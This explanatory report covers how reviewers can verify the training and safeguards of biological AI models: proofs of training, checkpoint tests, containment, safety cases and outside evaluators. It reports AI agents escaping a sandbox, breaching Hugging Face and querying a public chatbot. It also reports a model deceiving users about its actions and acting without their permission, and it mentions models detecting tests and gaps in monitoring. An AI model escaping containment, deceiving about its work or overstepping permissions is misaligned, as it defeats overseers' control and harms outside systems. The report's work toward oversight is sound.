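
With *p* at 1%, the chance of catching at least one false update is 99.3% if there are 500 but only 9.6% if there are 10. A team that needed only a few false updates could therefore often escape this part of the check. The verifier can ask for a higher *p*, but training then takes longer.

At 1%, the system added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory for a model with 2 billion parameters. That is a small overhead for what it offers, though the tests ran on no more than two chips and the largest model was much smaller than Evo 2. The practical version also assumes that the team can't forge or alter the program that signs the record, even though that program runs on the team's own computers. That assumption seems reasonable for a busy academic group but risky for a government. The record starts with the weights at the beginning of the run, so it can't show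 what a downloaded starting model had already learned.

A zero-knowledge proof would give a stronger guarantee. It is a mathematical proof that a computation followed stated rules, which a verifier can check without seeing the private data or weights. The obstacle is the time needed to produce one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A run of 5,000 steps that finishes in 10 to 20 minutes would need one to two weeks of proving on the same chip.

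Xia and colleagues also compare methods that require less computation. Trusted hardware is fast, but the verifier has to trust the company that made it. Alternatively, several providers can repeat the same computation, which works if at least one of them is honest.

Proving a whole training run is harder still, because it is long and partly random, and each step depends on the one before. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a two-stage system called ZkAudit. The developer first commits to a dataset and a set of weights, and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then ask questions about both. This could eventually suit hospital records, which a custodian may not want an outside auditor to read.

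### Whether the model can do more than the plan suggests

Even complete proof of what a model learned from would not establish what it can do. The team can get some early evidence from a pilot run, in which they train a much smaller version on a sample of the data and test it before committing to the full project.

A pilot with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens needs only 1% of the full run's compute. For the 3-billion-parameter model that a university could train in about eight days, that is 125 chip-hours instead of 12,500, or about two hours on 64 chips. By running pilots at several sizes, the team can plot how the results improve and extend the curve to the planned model.

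The curve usually works well for the average training error, but the average can hide a particular skill. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps in a row, and the model gets each step right with the same probability:

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

The model improves steadily at each step of a task, but a tester who scores only the complete task sees almost no improvement and then a sudden jump. Scoring the individual steps would give an earlier warning, if the team knows which steps matter.

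Pilots on small models can also miss an effect entirely. Maiwald and colleagues saw a clear drop in mutation prediction only in their two largest filtered models, so a team that tested only the three smaller sizes could have concluded that its filter did not affect that skill.

The team therefore needs to test the main model too, at checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. It could test at 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the planned compute, so that the compute doubles between tests. Large AI companies already plan similar tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares their policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which describes testing during training and before and after deployment, along with conditions for halting development.

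A team that knows the test questions in advance can train the model to do well, or badly, on them. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by having the trainer commit to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test material. The trainer then proves what the committed model scored on it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main parts of the proof took 131 seconds, and this time doesn't increase with the length of the training. The proof can't show which data the team used to train the model.

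A university can follow the same order of steps without the mathematics. The team first sends the reviewer a hash of the checkpoint. The reviewer then reveals the test, and a colleague outside the project runs it on the file with that hash. This requires the team to let the colleague use the weights.

A recent case from OpenAI shows why developers keep testing even when they know a great deal about a model. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. Although OpenAI had built the model's predecessor itself, it needed the tests to find that the new model was more deceptive than the predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more often went ahead without asking the user's permission.

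Checkpoint tests also have limits. A half-trained model may fail at something the finished one can do, and later fine-tuning or a connected tool may add abilities that no checkpoint had. Some general-purpose models can also detect tests. A poor score is therefore weaker evidence than a good one, which a model can't easily get by accident on a sound test.

### Whether the safeguards hold

A reviewer assessing data filtering needs to know both how many records the filter missed and how long the protection lasts once other people have the weights. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) used the BioRiskEval framework and found that current filtering may not be a very effective safeguard for open biological models.

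Filtering lasted longer in the language models that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues studied in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their filtered models stayed poor at the excluded subject through far more fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after training. The two papers tested different kinds of model on different tasks, so an applicant with a protein model can't cite *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that its own filter will last. A language model can also look up excluded material if it is connected to a search tool, so the reviewer should read the answer about filtering alongside the one about connected tools.

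The team can commission a durability test from specialists who work on a secure copy of the model and report only whether the protection held. The test costs more than measuring a filter's miss rate because few people have the necessary skills and secure facilities. A good result applies only to the methods and budget the specialists used.

Developers usually test AI agents inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them away from real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that a wave of similar admissions followed, including one about an Australian government website. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a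 "loss of control".

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had since isolated untrusted code more strongly, tightened its network restrictions and introduced continuous security testing. The next month, an agent found a gap in the internet restrictions and sent a query to a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training on its most capable models.

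The second failure is more useful to a reviewer because by then OpenAI knew about the danger, had spent heavily on fixing it and had good reason to look for gaps. On a form filled in that August, it could have sincerely described a well-designed sandbox and still been wrong. A small team that writes "the agent will run in an isolated environment" has probably checked much less.

The best check is to try to break the containment before the agent does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that teams of the company's strongest models now continuously try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI has also concluded that it shouldn't rely on a sandbox alone. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

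Monitoring takes a lot of computing and detects problems only after they have begun. OpenAI estimates that it adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. In those cases, an agent could therefore keep working for up to an hour after the system first detected a problem.

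Most biological projects don't need anything this elaborate. A protein model that takes a sequence and returns a number can't contact another computer. If an agent will run the model, the team needs a containment test, and a colleague should use the agent's account to check that the programs and connections meant to be blocked are blocked.

### When the project changes after approval

Research plans change for good reasons, such as when a better starting model comes out or a laboratory offers new measurements. The approval should therefore list the changes that require an amendment, a short update that the reviewer must accept before the team continues. The list should include changes to the starting model, the datasets or the release plan, a large increase in compute, and any newly connected tool.

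Each amendment should compare the project with the plan the reviewer first approved. If a team increases its dataset by 20% three times, and the reviewer compares each version only with the previous one, nobody may notice that the dataset has grown by 73%. Manifests also help, because hashes that no longer match the ones on file show the reviewer that the data have changed, even if the team forgot to mention it.

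Staged approval gives the reviewer more control. The reviewer might first approve only data preparation and a pilot, then decide separately on the main run and on release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold in August while it did smaller runs and tests. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside users. A funder can enforce the stages by paying for chip-hours one stage at a time.

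The main drawback is the delay. Suppose a team pauses halfway through its eight-day run while a committee takes ten working days, or two weeks, to decide. If the university keeps the 64 chips reserved, they will sit idle for about 21,500 chip-hours, more than the 12,500 the whole run needs. The team should book the committee's meeting before training starts, or save a checkpoint and let other people use the chips.

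Stopping conditions cover unplanned changes. They work better if the team builds them into the training software, so that the run pauses automatically when a test score passes the limit and a second person has to approve the restart. This protects against a tired researcher ignoring the limit in order to finish. The pause won't trigger if the team never measures the score, so the reviewer should also set a deadline for reporting each result.

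### One safeguard written two ways

A form records what a team says about a safeguard, but a safety case must also give reasons to believe it. In the hypothetical vaccine-design project, where a chat assistant runs the model on a university's servers, the team might write on a form: "The assistant will run in an isolated environment with no internet access. The lead engineer will set this up before the first run."

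That is a decent answer, since it names the person and the deadline. A safety case for the same safeguard might contain:

| Part of the case | Invented text |
|---|---|
| Claim | During testing, the assistant can't contact or change any computer outside the project server |
| Scope | Version 1.2 of the assistant, with three approved programs, on the server as configured on 3 March |
| Argument | The assistant's account has no rights outside the server, and a firewall blocks outgoing connections. Either barrier would be enough |
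| Evidence | The university's security team made 200 attempts to get out, and none succeeded |
| Known doubts | The same administrator account controls both barriers. The security team tested an earlier version of the assistant |
| What would invalidate the case | A new program, a new version, or any outgoing connection in the logs |

The team says that either barrier would be enough, but laying out the argument shows that a mistake in one administrator account could remove both. The form would have hidden this problem. The reviewer can ask for separate accounts before the first run.

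The evidence is also weaker than it looks. If each attempt had a 1.5% chance of success, 200 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the test can't rule out a barrier that fails about once in 67 attempts. An agent could make 67 attempts in a few minutes and might try things the security team didn't think of.

A team can assemble this case before training because it can test the server with an existing assistant. It can't test what the new model will be able to do that way, so a safety case written before training will have good evidence for some claims and only a plan for collecting evidence for others. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes safety cases mainly as arguments about whether to deploy a system, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* also covers decisions to develop one, and counts training and fine-tuning as development.

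### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases in training

In September 2026, the month of the second containment failure, OpenAI proposed making this kind of argument a routine part of its own work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

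The guidelines cover three kinds of safeguard: containment, live monitoring, and training that discourages harmful behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should store records of agents' actions where nobody can edit them, and that the system should automatically pause any run that might lead to harm. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the earlier stage in which a model learns from its main dataset, or to deployment.

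*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese business news report by 卜, describes how OpenAI would review each case. A colleague who didn't write the case looks for flaws in its argument and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the argument. If someone finds a new problem that could undermine the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause all affected runs at once.

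This is far more demanding than any of the forms for biological projects, and by November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. But everyone with a veto works for the company, so the proposal does little to reduce the pressure to approve a run the company wants. thezvi welcomes the guidelines as a large improvement if OpenAI fully carries them out, but doubts they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants an attempted escape to count as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. That rule would also suit smaller projects, because a blocked attempt still shows that the agent tried to escape.

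The dissent report is the easiest part to adopt. A university could ask a researcher from another group to spend a day writing down how the safeguards might fail, and require the applicant to reply. This would take far less work than a full safety case and would reveal some of the same problems.

### What outside evaluators need to see and report

An outside evaluator can test a model without a stake in its success, but only if the developer provides enough access. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, follows AEF-1, a standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Under AEF-1, the evaluator asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one people will use, and another without safety filters or safety training. Testing the second version shows what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards. If the access wasn't enough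 to judge the risk, SecureBio says so in its public report.

SecureBio never accepts funding that depends on the results. Developers can see a report in advance and ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't have a finding removed just because it makes them look bad. SecureBio also keeps some test questions private and compares a model's scores on them with its scores on the other questions, which can reveal whether the developer has trained the model on the test.

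*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a report on chemical or biological tests of an AI model should contain. The report should state which version of the model the evaluators tested, which safeguards were active, how many times they ran the test and how uncertain the result is. It should also state which results would show that the model has, or lacks, a worrying capability, and describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean. A funder could copy these requirements into its conditions for a checkpoint test. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test could still meet it in full if the report describes the test clearly.

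Evaluators' access inside a company is harder to settle. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask Apollo to leave out a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the omissions affect its conclusions.

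Critics say this falls well short of the promise. A researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each group and decides much of what they can investigate. In October, METR had described the ideal as access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

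OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. This reply is partly fair, since AEF-1 and STREAM were designed for testing models and reporting the results, and neither covers whether an evaluator should be able to read staff messages. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Because the founders are the companies under review, outsiders would need to control the body's access rules to meet the critics' objections.

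Evaluators' time matters as much as their access. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. An evaluator's report should state how much of the evidence a person read.

### What a university group can afford

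The costs below are for the 3-billion-parameter model, which needs 12,500 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the training run itself costs $37,500. The staff times are rough estimates.

| Check | Extra cost | Within reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest with hashes | About a day of staff time | Yes |
| Inspection of code and logs | One or two days of a colleague's time | Yes |
| Dissent report | A day for the critic and a day for the reply | Yes |
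| Pilot at a tenth of the size | 125 chip-hours, or $375 | Yes |
| Checkpoint tests against a public tool | Several days of staff time, plus some computing | Usually |
| Record of every update, with 1% repeated | Up to 2,375 chip-hours, or about $7,100 | If the funder pays |
| Outside team on the scale of Apollo's | 24 person-months | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the whole run | About 12.5 million chip-hours, or $37.5 million | No |

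The figure for the update record assumes that the 19% overhead is the same on 64 chips as on two. The last row applies the 1,000-fold overhead of proving a fine-tuning step to a full training run, so the true figure could be very different. No plausible correction would bring it within a university's budget, though.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models aren't among the most advanced, starts with low-cost evaluations. A university could do the same by comparing its checkpoint with the best public tool and bringing in specialists only if the checkpoint does much better. The university may not have to pay the specialists. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and accepts no funding for other work, and a funder with several biological projects could pay one evaluator to serve them all.

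Funders shouldn't budget for checks as a percentage of the computing bill. The 29-hour fine-tuning run described earlier would cost $87 at the same price, so even a one-day inspection would cost several times as much as the training. The inspection is still worth paying for if that run teaches an open model about dangerous viruses.
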